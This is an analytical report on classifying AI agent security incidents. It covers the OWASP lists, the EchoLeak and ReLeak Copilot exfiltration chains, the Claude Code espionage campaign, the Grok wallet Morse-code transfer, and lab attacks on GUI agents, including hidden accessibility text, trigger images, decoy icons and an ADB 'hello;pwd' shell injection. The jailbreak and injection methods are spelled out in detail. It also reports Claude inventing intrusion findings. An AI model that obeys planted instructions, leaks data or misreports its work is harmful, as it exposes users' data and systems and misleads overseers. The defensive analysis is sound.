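What counts as "excessive" also depends on the agent's task. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that reducing agents' freedom to act would leave them less able to find and close their own security gaps. That may be true of an agent whose job is to repair systems, but an assistant that summarises mail does not need permission to send it. An investigator who uses this label therefore has to establish the agent's task before judging its permissions.

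### The practitioner vote and the incident data

Earlier editions of OWASP's LLM list relied on practitioners' votes. For 2026, OWASP also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to ReversingLabs. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 of them, about 86%, as detailed enough to sort. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter, because the project leads did not want one unusual year to override practitioners' judgment.

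A simplified calculation shows how much protection that gives the voters' favourite. Suppose each source scored every risk from 0 to 10. A risk with 10 from the voters and 1 from the incident data would beat one with 6 from the voters and 10 from the data:

$$0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 1 = 7.75 \qquad 0.75 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 10 = 7.00$$

Prompt injection received the most votes and stayed first on OWASP's top ten list for the third edition in a row. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the list if entries had been ranked by raw incident count.

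Misinformation showed the widest gap in the other direction. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data. It rose from ninth to seventh on the list. The votes and the incident data matched on sensitive information disclosure, which stayed second, and on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. Unbounded consumption, the runaway use of computing resources, rose from tenth to sixth, mainly because practitioners grew more worried about its cost.

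OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard against it that few clean attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, particularly if companies have limited what a deceived model can do. Filters are a less convincing explanation, since the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* got past most of the published defences they were tested against.

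The way incidents are recorded could also explain much of the gap. Someone who enters the contract leak in a database may file it as a disclosure of confidential information, and a classifier can't correct this if the record leaves out the mechanism. Vulnerability databases also list flaws that researchers reported before anyone exploited them, so not all of OWASP's 6,639 "incidents" caused harm. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, said the vote reflects what practitioners worry about while the data shows what has caused harm. His description of the data fits the AI-harm database better than the vulnerability databases.

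The defence effect is also difficult to test with these data. If a high incident count is treated as evidence that a risk is serious, and a low count as evidence that teams are working hard to prevent it, no count could move prompt injection down the list. Figures on attempted attacks, including failed ones, would help settle this, because a strong defence should leave many attempts and few successes.

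### Prompt injection in six of the ten agentic categories

OWASP's review of agent security gives prompt injection a much larger role than the incident count does. According to Help Net Security, the review links most of the incidents it discusses to prompt injection and maps it to six of the ten categories in the agentic list. Both findings can be true, because an analyst who sorts each incident into one category may record only its outcome, even though tracing the sequence of events will often reveal an injection near the start.

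*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a case in which a single incident fits several codes. A user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. The project's description contains a hidden one-line instruction for any AI to download and run a program from a hostile address, and the assistant follows it. The instruction redirects the agent (ASI01), the agent misuses its command tool (ASI02), and hostile code runs (ASI05). An analyst could add ASI04 because the project is an outside component. Deleting the instruction from the project's description would have prevented the incident.

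The six-in-ten figure counts categories, not incidents. It means that a category code alone often won't establish whether an injection took place. ASI05, for example, would also fit a case in which the user typed the hostile command. The agentic list has no entry named "prompt injection", so an investigator has to record the technique separately.

OWASP's treatment of the Replit deletion shows how one incident can suggest different causes. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as their example of a rogue agent, while OWASP's later review concentrates on the permissions that made the deletion possible. The facts support both readings. "Rogue agent" describes the behaviour and suggests work on the model, but an administrator can act immediately only on "excessive agency", which describes the conditions and suggests changing the account or the approval step.

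### The lists as vocabulary and as causal categories

The lists are useful as a shared vocabulary. A bank and a software company that both record ASI04 can find each other's cases and compare defences, even if they use different names for the problem internally. The 2026 LLM list has an appendix that links its ten risks to nine other schemes, including ATLAS, CWE and the agentic list. According to Invicti, it also specifies the version of each scheme used.

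The lists also help people think of possibilities they might miss. Microsoft calls its taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and tells developers to ask whether each failure mode could occur in their system, under what conditions, and which control would stop it. An investigator can ask the same questions after an incident. Without them, someone who finds hidden white text in an email may stop there and never check the account's permissions.

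Even when used only as vocabulary, the codes are ambiguous without a year. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026. The 2023 list had an entry for insecure plugin design, which OWASP later divided between excessive agency and supply chain. A chart of incidents by code across those years would show changes caused only by the renumbering.

Links between schemes can mislead in a similar way. The *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a personal project, groups OWASP's prompt injection entry, ASI01 and AML.T0051 under one heading for prompt manipulation. This helps readers find guidance, but replacing one code with another can change what a record means, because ASI01 describes a redirected agent and AML.T0051 describes a technique that can also lead to several other results.

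The case against using attack types as causal categories is that a designer can't tell from the type where to put the defence. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, compares an attack on the numerical representation of a model's input with a document that plants false material in an agent's memory. A list may class both as "adversarial inputs", but the first needs a defence in the model and the second needs one in the memory system. Chu also objects that such lists leave out time. A document read today may corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later, when nothing in the current session looks suspicious.

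Chu proposes classifying attacks by seven layers of the agent system, from the underlying model to governance, and by how long they take to act. This is more useful for choosing a defence, but there is little evidence yet that different people would apply it consistently. Chu alone classified the 116 surveyed papers and did not formally test agreement with a second reader. Some papers needed more than one position in the scheme, so the categories still overlap.

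Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, gives a practical reason not to stop at "prompt injection" as a cause. He told ReversingLabs that when the list began, injection seemed comparable to SQL injection and largely avoidable with care, but that practitioners now regard it as inevitable. The 2026 edition therefore recommends building systems in which a successful injection breaks nothing important. On that view, the finding that matters for repair usually concerns permissions or approval. Taken too far, however, this view would excuse an operator who made no effort to isolate strangers' emails, even though better isolation might have prevented the leak.

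Dehghantanha records an attack's goal, vector, preconditions, path and persistence separately. An analyst can therefore list overly broad credentials as a precondition and doesn't have to choose between them and prompt injection. In the contract leak, the goal was to steal data, the vector was an email, and the precondition was an account that could send mail. The path ran from the hidden line to the model's tool call, and nothing persisted after the session. An analyst can add an OWASP or ATLAS code to any of these entries without using it to classify the whole incident.

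## Case reports of injected instructions and jailbroken agents

Published cases are less complete than an invented leak, for which an analyst can easily fill in the goal, vector, preconditions and path. Researchers who build an attack can document every step but usually have no victim to report, while companies that investigate real attacks often see only the attacker's side or only the victim's.

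### EchoLeak, from an email to an outgoing request

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the mail, files and chats the employee can open and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, told Microsoft that an outsider could exploit this search with a single email. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak or CVE-2025-32711, in May, and the details became public in June.

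Ravia (2025) gives the team's own account of the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

1. The attacker sent a long email with instructions that seemed to be meant for the employee. It never mentioned an AI, and Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions did not flag it.
2. The email covered many workplace topics, which made Copilot's search more likely to find some part of it relevant to an ordinary question.
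3. The employee asked Copilot such a question, and the software put the email into the prompt alongside internal material.
4. The model followed the email's instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its prompt, added it to a web address on the attacker's server, and gave that address as the source of an image.
5. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but its filter missed one of the formats in which a link can appear.
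6. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. A security policy allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those sites, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address passed to it. It fetched the attacker's address, and the secret arrived in the attacker's server log.

The email also contained an instruction not to refer to it, so Copilot did not list it as a source. According to *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), the employee would have seen at most a broken image or link.

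The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of disclosures about agents, points out that the employee still had to use Copilot.

### Injection and the web weaknesses it needed

The best evidence that EchoLeak is a prompt injection is that the attacker had no access to Copilot, which only employees could use. An outsider could only send them content. The employee's question was ordinary, so the instruction to collect secrets can only have come from the email. Ravia considers indirect prompt injection the best classification. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Microsoft's official description, "AI command injection".

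The attack also needed two familiar web security weaknesses. The link filter was incomplete, and an approved Teams service fetched any address it received, independently of the model. Without the injection, however, the attacker would have had no secret to put in the address.

Ravia describes the versions of the attack that failed. Copilot removed ordinary links, and the browser blocked images from the attacker's own site. A route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared sites, worked only if the employee accepted an invitation from the attacker. If the Teams service had refused outside addresses, the attacker could still have used the SharePoint route or a link that the employee had to click. The Teams weakness was therefore necessary only for a leak that required no click, so an investigator has to define the harm precisely before asking whether a condition was necessary for it.

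Experts who agree on these facts still classify them differently. Reddy and Gujral assign the steps to five categories in OWASP's 2023 list for LLM applications, and also to older web categories such as broken access control. Ravia names three LLM categories by number but doesn't give the list's year. OWASP renumbers the list between editions, so it is unclear how far the two classifications agree, beyond both putting prompt injection first.

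Ravia would prefer a narrower term, "LLM scope violation", for cases in which untrusted instructions make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares this with buffer overflows, a type of programming error. Once programmers had a separate name for overflows in the stack, one area of memory, they could develop a defence specific to them. A defence against scope violations could look for outside emails with instructions about material beyond the email itself. But honest emails contain such instructions too, for instance when a client asks for the latest version of a contract.

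The attack was also less novel than its publicity suggested. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a post named after Ravia's, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. All of them combined access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. EchoLeak was new in that the victim neither clicked anything nor pointed the assistant to the hostile document.

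### Why EchoLeak counts as demonstrated harm

EchoLeak targeted a real product, and Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their title. But they report no evidence that anyone used the attack outside research, and they credit the private disclosure with preventing harm. Kumar and colleagues record EchoLeak as demonstrated rather than realized, because they count harm as realized only if a real party suffered a consequence.

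*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both scores describe what an attacker could do with the flaw, so they can't establish whether anyone exploited it. An unused flaw can score as high as one used to steal a company's files.

The finding of no harm depends mainly on Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw, reported in SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft runs the service and is better placed to check than anyone else. Customers would have struggled to check because the browser's request went to a Microsoft address. ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, was even harder to see. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that the stolen data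 left from the provider's servers, so the theft might not appear in the customer's records at all. "No known victims" is therefore weaker evidence that nobody was harmed for attacks of this kind than for malware that leaves files on a victim's computer.

### ReLeak and the return of the same injection

In December 2026 the same research team, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers used AI agents to write and test hostile prompts. Each attack began with an email that got Copilot to gather data the employee could access, and each had its own way out:

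- Copilot put the data in an image address, which Microsoft's search engine Bing then fetched.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing an address, which Microsoft's background software then visited.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data directly to an outside server, from a sandbox that should have had no outside connection.

Microsoft patched the sandbox flaw in September and the other two in November. Cato knew of no affected customers, so ReLeak, like EchoLeak, is a demonstration. An analyst working from headlines could easily record it as an attack on real companies after seeing Fadilpašić (2026), *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. The article itself also describes a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims".

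EchoLeak and ReLeak together reveal more about causes than either does alone. Microsoft had closed the route EchoLeak used to get data out a year and a half before ReLeak, but attackers could still use hostile emails to control the assistant and get data out by other routes. Closing a route passes the counterfactual test for the attack that used it but does little to stop the next one. The Next Web draws a similar conclusion from SearchLeak, a one-click attack on Copilot's enterprise search, and describes prompt injection as the ingredient that makes old web vulnerabilities dangerous again.

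An investigator should still name more than the injection. Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping outside emails out of prompts that contain internal documents. This repair would apply to every exit for the data, though they accept that Copilot would then miss some relevant information. It removes the combination of untrusted text and private data, which an investigator would overlook by recording only "hostile email" or only "faulty link filter".

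A browser agent can expose the same kind of data without any hostile text. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *AI agent security* that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome started built-in tasks in response to a click without checking that the click came from the user. Another browser extension could forge the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail. This happened silently if the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode. The model received a legitimate task from its own software, so the entry point was an ordinary software flaw.

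### An injection with a known victim

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on attackers who used its models, describes an injection that caused harm. A Russian-speaking criminal group planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox. This gave the group the credentials stored there, including production API keys for paid access to models from several providers. The group then used the stolen keys to run further attacks at the vendor's expense.

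The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar techniques. It was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed.

The vendor lost working credentials, so the incident caused actual harm. The planted instructions make this an injection, but over-permission may also be a root cause. A system that processes outside material for testing is a poor place to keep production keys, and a key with a low spending limit might have served the same purpose. Anthropic's account is too brief to settle this, because it omits what form the instructions took, which model followed them, and whether the evaluations needed those particular keys. EchoLeak is far better documented, although it caused no known harm.

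### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which the attackers were the users themselves, not outsiders targeting a user as in the Copilot attacks. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

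The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to common security-testing tools through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. They got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be carrying out defensive tests, and by having their software split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked legitimate individually.

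Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours mapping a target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it. A human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Operators also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take.

This was a jailbreak, not a prompt injection in the narrow sense, because the attackers got around the maker's rules rather than an operator's instructions. The other labels don't help explain the incident. The attackers chose the tools themselves, so the permissions matched the task, and they also gave the human approval that high-impact steps required.

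The label "jailbreak" does not distinguish lying to a model about facts, as these attackers did to Claude, from talking it out of a rule, for example by disguising a forbidden request as a bedtime story. The distinction matters for the fix because companies do hire specialists to break into their systems, and much of the work would have been acceptable if the attackers' story had been true. Stricter refusals on single requests would therefore also stop honest testers, and would miss tasks that look harmless in isolation. Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity was sustained, which could not be seen from any single request. It banned the accounts, extended its classifiers and began work on earlier detection of autonomous attacks.

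Anthropic's evidence is strongest for the requests sent to Claude, which it could examine directly. They came at rates of up to several operations per second, too fast for a person to have typed each one. The percentage of work done by AI is less certain because it depends on how one counts work. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only the use of its own model. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work, so its record of an intrusion did not prove that the intrusion had succeeded.

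The account also does not establish which deception mattered. The false identity alone might have been enough, or splitting the task alone might have been. A developer choosing between identity checks and monitoring across sessions would want to know, and only comparing the two deceptions could settle it.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among state services, criminal groups and individuals. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media organisations and related bodies, and gained internal access to at least 14. The activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys and mixed the requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners. These account holders were additional victims, unlike in the 2025 campaign, where banning the account holders meant banning the attackers. The name on an account identifies who pays for it, so an investigator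 needs other evidence, such as network addresses or a change in behaviour, to establish who is using it.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and warns that they are not typical misuse. They are few compared with the 832 accounts Anthropic banned for cyber-related violations in the year to March 2026.

### The Grok wallet transfer

On 4 May 2026, someone took about three billion cryptocurrency tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, the AI chatbot on the social network X. The incident also involved Bankrbot, an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to posts. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that the attacker never obtained the wallet's private keys, the secret codes that normally authorise a transfer.

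According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the attacker sent Grok's wallet a membership token for Bankrbot's club, then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it on to Bankrbot. The translation was an order to transfer tokens from the wallet, which Grok posted and Bankrbot carried out. ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* adds that the membership token had expanded what the wallet could do, and that the attacker returned 80% of the money after being identified.

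Most accounts call this a prompt injection, but the label depends on which agent you look at. The labels in the table are inferences from what each party could see, not statements by the companies.

| Party | What it could see | Label it could defend | Repair that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's maker | A user asked for a translation and Grok supplied it | Direct prompt injection, or no attack on Grok at all | Stop Grok from posting orders to other agents |
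| Bankrbot's operator | A clear order came from the account linked to the wallet | Indirect prompt injection by way of Grok | Stop treating Grok's posts as the owner's orders |
| Wallet's owner | A large transfer went out that the owner had not requested | Over-permission or missing approval | Limit transfers, or require confirmation |

Grok's maker has a stronger defense than it first appears. Translating Morse code is harmless, even when the message is an order. The translation became dangerous because Bankrbot treated Grok's words as instructions from the wallet's owner. But Grok's maker could have foreseen that a chatbot with a linked wallet should not repeat strangers' text to a payment agent.

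Bankrbot may not have been deceived in the usual sense either. In EchoLeak, the model treated a stranger's email as if it had authority, whereas Bankrbot received its order from an account it was designed to treat as authorised. If ordinary code granted the account that authority, the fault was in authorisation, and a model that resisted every injection would not have helped. If a language model granted it, "prompt injection" fits better. The public posts do not show which of the two happened.

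None of the accounts identifies a safety rule that Grok broke, which weakens the case for calling the incident a jailbreak, although disguising text in a code is a familiar way to get past a model's safety training. The membership token suggests a different cause, a weakness in how Bankrbot granted permissions. If a stranger could expand a wallet's powers by sending it an unrequested token, that weakness existed before anyone wrote to Grok.

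*AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, labels the attack a prompt injection but attributes it to weaknesses in both wallet permissions and prompt controls. It also classifies the harm as realized, which is right even if most of the money came back, since the owner lost control of the tokens and recovered them only because the attacker cooperated.

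### Hostile text, accounts and victims

| Case | Where the hostile text was | Whose account or credentials the agent used | Who suffered harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak and ReLeak | An incoming email | The employee's | No known victim |
| Evaluation sandbox | Inside an AI vendor's test system | The vendor's | The vendor |
| Espionage campaign | The attackers' own requests | The attackers' for Claude, and stolen ones for the targets | The organisations they broke into |
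| Grok transfer | A public post, then Grok's reply | The wallet linked to Grok | The wallet's owner |

In the injection cases, the agent used the victim's own access against the victim, whereas the victims of the espionage campaign were outsiders who may never have used Claude. Investigators can see this difference without knowing how the model processed the text, and it determines who can fix the problem. An employer can restrict what its own assistant reads and sends. A chemical company has its ordinary defences against intruders, but it has no control over a stranger's Claude account, where only Anthropic could act.

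The Grok transfer is hard to label because an attacker wrote the order, but Bankrbot received it under Grok's name. An investigator who started from Bankrbot's records would find a valid instruction from a recognised account and might stop there, without tracing the order back one more step to the attacker.

The quality of the evidence also varies from column to column. For EchoLeak, the researchers know where the injected text was because they put it there. For the Grok transfer, the cryptocurrency ledger is public, so anyone can verify where the tokens went, but the ledger doesn't record why Bankrbot accepted the order.

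### What a single case report cannot establish

A detail that makes a case memorable may have had no effect on the outcome. Nearly every account of the Grok transfer mentions Morse code, but none reports an attempt to send the same order in plain English, which might have worked equally well. If so, a filter for coded messages would not have prevented the transfer. Ravia's account of EchoLeak is stronger because it includes failed versions of the attack, which serve as rough comparisons. But it gives no success rate for the version that worked, so a reader can't tell whether it worked almost every time or only occasionally.

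A case report also cannot establish how common an attack is, because researchers publish the attacks that succeed and a company can report only the misuse it detects.

Further reports of the same event may also add little to the first. The OECD entry on the Grok transfer carries a summary written by AI, and the AI Incident Database relies on articles by other outlets, so they may agree only because they had the same source. The reports differ mostly on the value of the tokens, which TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok* puts at between $155,000 and $200,000. Such records often contain errors of detail. Wang and colleagues checked 253 of them against more detailed sources and corrected 76, usually in a number, a date or the name of a model. Kumar and colleagues require a link and a supporting quotation for every entry in their registry, but they caution that this does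 not amount to independently reproducing the event.

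## Experiments with instructions and fake controls on the screen

Researchers who attack an agent in a laboratory can repeat and vary the attack, so they can measure the success rates that most case reports lack. Many of their experiments test agents that read a screen and then click or type, as a person does. "UI injection" is a common label for attacks on these agents, but it has several meanings.

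### What "UI injection" can mean

The label can refer to at least five things:

- Hostile text: a review or calendar entry contains an instruction to the agent.
- A fake control: a pop-up, button or login form imitates part of the interface.
- An altered image: small changes to a photo's pixels steer the model, though a person sees an ordinary photo.
- A decoy: a harmless icon with no instruction draws the agent's click away from the right place.
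- Anything typed into a chat box, on the reasoning that the box is part of the interface.

The chat-box meaning is too loose for an incident report because it doesn't separate attackers from victims. It covers both a user's jailbreak and a letter that a user pastes in without knowing it is hostile. Even the stricter meanings fit EchoLeak poorly, because Copilot's search fetched the hostile email without using a screen.

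Researchers more often use the term "environmental injection". *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as indirect prompt injection in a graphical interface, where the attacker puts instructions into what the agent sees. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any attack that comes from the agent's surroundings rather than the user's input, including altered images that contain no readable instruction.

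They also sort these attacks by the attacker's privileges. Someone who controls a website can rewrite the whole page, while an ordinary user can only upload a photo or post a comment. This helps an investigator narrow down the suspects. A fake button in a shop's own checkout page points to the shop or to someone who broke into its site, but anyone with an account could have written a review containing malicious instructions.

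### How an agent perceives a screen

An agent may receive a screen as page code, an accessibility tree, a screenshot, or a combination of these. The operating system provides the accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen, for tools such as screen readers.

| Channel | What the model receives | Attacks that reach it | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page code | The page's text, links, buttons and forms | Hostile comments, added form fields | Nothing, if the code hides the addition |
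| Accessibility tree | Each element's text, description and position | Instructions in a description or in an element that is never drawn | Nothing, if the element is never drawn |
| Screenshot | An image of the screen | Text inside pictures, pop-ups, decoys, altered photos | Pop-ups and decoys, but not very faint text |

Ordinary text in a comment reaches an agent through any of these channels. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) planted such text in comments and advertisements and tested four web agents, including OpenAI's Operator. They worded the text as help with the user's task, for example as a system note recommending another site for a fuller analysis. The attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the harmful action attempted.

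The accessibility tree can contain text that the user never sees. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) built an Android app that displayed harmless content but also had an element, not drawn on the screen, with an instruction for the agent to open the phone's settings and report its build number. They tested it on MobileRun, an agent framework, with two open models. The agent obeyed in 16 of 20 runs without screenshots and in 16 of 20 with them, even though the screenshots did not show the instruction.

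Screenshots can also contain text that people can't see. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) put text on a phone's screen at 2% opacity, too faint for a person to see. Six models read it in 18 to 20 of 20 trials. The text was only "This is a line of text", so the trials did not test whether the models would obey a hidden instruction.

An attacker can also alter only the text version of the screen or only the screenshot. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) describes such attacks on phone agents. One template adds a near-copy of the right button to the text version and marks the real button as outdated. The matching template for screenshots adds a message that a green button is the fastest route. A saved screenshot would reveal the screenshot attack but not the text attack.

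### Hostile text and fake dialogs on phones

Jin and colleagues built MobileProbe, a system that tests phone agents automatically. Earlier tests put a hostile message at a fixed point in a task and recorded the agent as safe even if it took another route and never saw the message. MobileProbe first runs the agent on the task without an attack to find its route. It then chooses a screen on that route where the agent is about to do something important, writes a message to suit that screen, and revises the message after each failed attack.

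The experiments used three agents and 83 attack cases in 12 apps. In 44 cases, hostile text appeared inside ordinary content such as an email, and in the other 39, an app showed a fake dialog. One agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, another combined that model with a smaller one that located items on the screen, and the third ran on GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small open model.

MobileProbe succeeded in 85% to 86% of cases, depending on the agent. Fixed templates placed on the same screens succeeded in 7% and 8% of cases against the two Gemini-based agents and 35% against GUI-Owl. Most of the gain came from revision, since without it MobileProbe succeeded in only 28.5% of cases against Gemini.

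The 85% figure allows the attacker up to 15 attempts per case. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 12% per attempt would be enough to produce it:

$$1 - (1 - 0.12)^{15} \approx 0.85$$

The attempts were not independent, because each revision drew on earlier failures, but the calculation shows how much the figure may differ from the risk posed by a single hostile message. Success rates also depend on how success is defined. For a fake dialog, Jin and colleagues counted any click on "Accept", regardless of what happened next. For hostile text, they usually checked for a real effect, such as a sent message, but a language model could also count an attempt as a success if the agent tried but lacked the skill to finish.

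The test of routes is more directly useful to investigators. When a security expert chose the location in advance, 12% to 23% of runs never displayed the hostile content. Choosing the location separately for each agent cut this to 4% to 6%. GUI-Owl, the weakest agent, missed the content most often when the expert chose the location, so it could have looked safer than it was because it often failed to reach the content.

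### Pop-ups during harmless tasks

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested desktop agents on 300 tasks in which the user's request was harmless but something dangerous arose while the agent carried it out. In 50 of these tasks, a pop-up showed misleading text tailored to the task. The attack counted as successful if the agent clicked the option to trust the pop-up rather than the option to reject it.

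The six open models fell for 92% to 100% of the pop-ups. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell for 94% and Claude 4.5 Opus for 44%, although both models are from the same maker and generation.

Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted an attack as successful if the agent failed in any of the runs. An investigator estimating how likely one user's agent was to click needs the rate for a single run. If every task were equally risky and the runs independent, that rate would be about 61% for Sonnet and 18% for Opus.

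### Trigger images on changing pages

A trigger image is a photo whose pixels an attacker has adjusted to make a model take an action the attacker chose. Earlier researchers often tested such images on pages that hardly changed. On a real shopping site, the same photo appears in different positions and beside different products.

Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore trained their images, in a system called Chameleon, on thousands of simulated pages with varying layouts and content. Their training minimised this quantity:

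$$L = L_{\text{action}} + 0.3 \times \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{outside}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{inside}}}$$

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to open the attacker's web address. The second compares the model's average attention outside the photo with its average attention inside it, and falls as the model concentrates on the photo. Attention is an internal measure of how strongly the model draws on each part of the screen. No pixel value could change by more than 32 steps on a scale of 255.

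The experiments tested four open models on simulated versions of six websites, with 1,200 screenshots for each site. Average success rates ranged from 17% to 50% across models. Two older methods succeeded only 4% to 11% of the time under the same conditions, so high rates on unchanging pages are weak evidence of how well a method works on real websites.

The attacker needs access to the model's internals, which is possible for open models but not normally for commercial ones. Images made for one model sometimes worked on closely related models, but none worked when moved between LLaVA-1.5-13B and the other three models, which belong to a different family.

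One defence was to tell the agent to ignore malicious instructions in what it saw. On one social media site, this reduced the attack's success rate against LLaVA only from 60.75% to 60.21%. Adding slight random noise to the photo reduced it to about 12%, but visibly spoiled the photo. The difference suggests the model was not treating the photo as an instruction in the usual sense.

### Decoy icons: injection or deception?

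Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used no malicious content in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* They added harmless icons from real interfaces to 885 screenshots, each paired with a request such as pressing a particular button. A language model chose the icons and their positions over up to five rounds. The icons could not cover the correct target or look too much like it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most robust of the nine models in the main comparison, missed its target in about 22% of cases, against 3% when the icons and positions were random. It clicked one of the planted icons in about 15% of cases. GUI-Owl-7B missed in 52% of cases, against 23% with random icons. The comparison with random icons separates the effect of a well-chosen decoy from that of clutter. But the experiment tested single clicks on still images, so no agent had a chance to notice a mistake and go back.

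Yang and colleagues call their method "UI Element Injection" because the attacker inserts a decoy icon into the interface. The icon contains no instruction, so this is not prompt injection. The agent is still trying to do what the user asked, so "deception" describes the cause better than "injection", which describes how the icon got there. The decoy also fits poorly under Microsoft's category of visual attacks on computer-use agents, which concerns content that instructs the agent.

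It is useful to distinguish attacks that change the agent's task from those that change its understanding of the screen. In the terms that Ezell and colleagues borrowed from accident research, obeying malicious instructions in a review is mainly an error of decision, while clicking a fake control is an error of observation. Better separation of instructions from data could prevent the first error but not the second. To avoid the second, the agent needs to check what it is about to click.

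A fake login page is also deception. Zhang, Xie and colleagues wrote an app that covered the messaging service WeChat with a copy of its login screen as soon as WeChat opened. All five agent frameworks they tested entered the user's credentials in all 20 trials. The agents were following the user's instruction to log in, but they did so on the fake screen.

Other cases are mixed. A pop-up that reads "Your session has expired, click Accept to continue" contains both a false claim and an instruction. A trigger image changes the agent's task without any words that a filter could find.

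Some attacks work without deceiving the agent. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes one in which the screen changes after the agent takes a screenshot but before it clicks. The agent may have chosen the right button, but the click lands on an element that the attacker has moved into its place. To do this, the attacker must already be running code in the user's desktop session. The fault lies in the timing of ordinary software, so making the agent better at resisting hostile text would not help.

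### Android agents and the shell command

The five frameworks that Zhang, Xie and colleagues studied run on a computer and control an Android phone through a debugging tool called ADB. To type a message on the phone, the vulnerable frameworks build a command by joining strings:

`adb shell input text ` + *message*

They pass the result to the computer's shell, the program that interprets typed commands. If the message is `hello;pwd`, the shell treats the semicolon as the end of one command, so it sends "hello" to the phone and then runs `pwd`, a harmless command, on the computer. An attacker could replace `pwd` with a harmful command.

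The researchers placed text on the phone's screen that made the agent type such a message, which opened the computer's calculator. The attack worked in all 20 trials against each of four frameworks: AppAgent, AppAgentX, MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3. It failed against the fifth, Open-AutoGLM, because that framework first encodes messages in Base64, a format that contains no semicolons.

They also ran a longer attack on AppAgent, in which the user asked the agent to send a WeChat message to Alice. A hostile app on the phone had permission to draw over other apps and use shared storage, but it did not control the computer.

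1. The app displayed faint text telling the agent to wait three seconds before its next screenshot.
2. AppAgent saved a screenshot in the phone's shared storage before copying it to the computer. The app used the delay to alter the file.
3. The altered image told the agent to replace the message with text that contained a command.
4. The model followed that instruction, and the computer ran the command.

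This incident combines a screen injection with an ordinary command injection. Without the hostile text, the agent would have typed the user's message. If the code had passed the message as a separate argument, the shell would not have run any part of it. The hostile text and the way the code passed the message therefore both pass the counterfactual test for the takeover of the computer.

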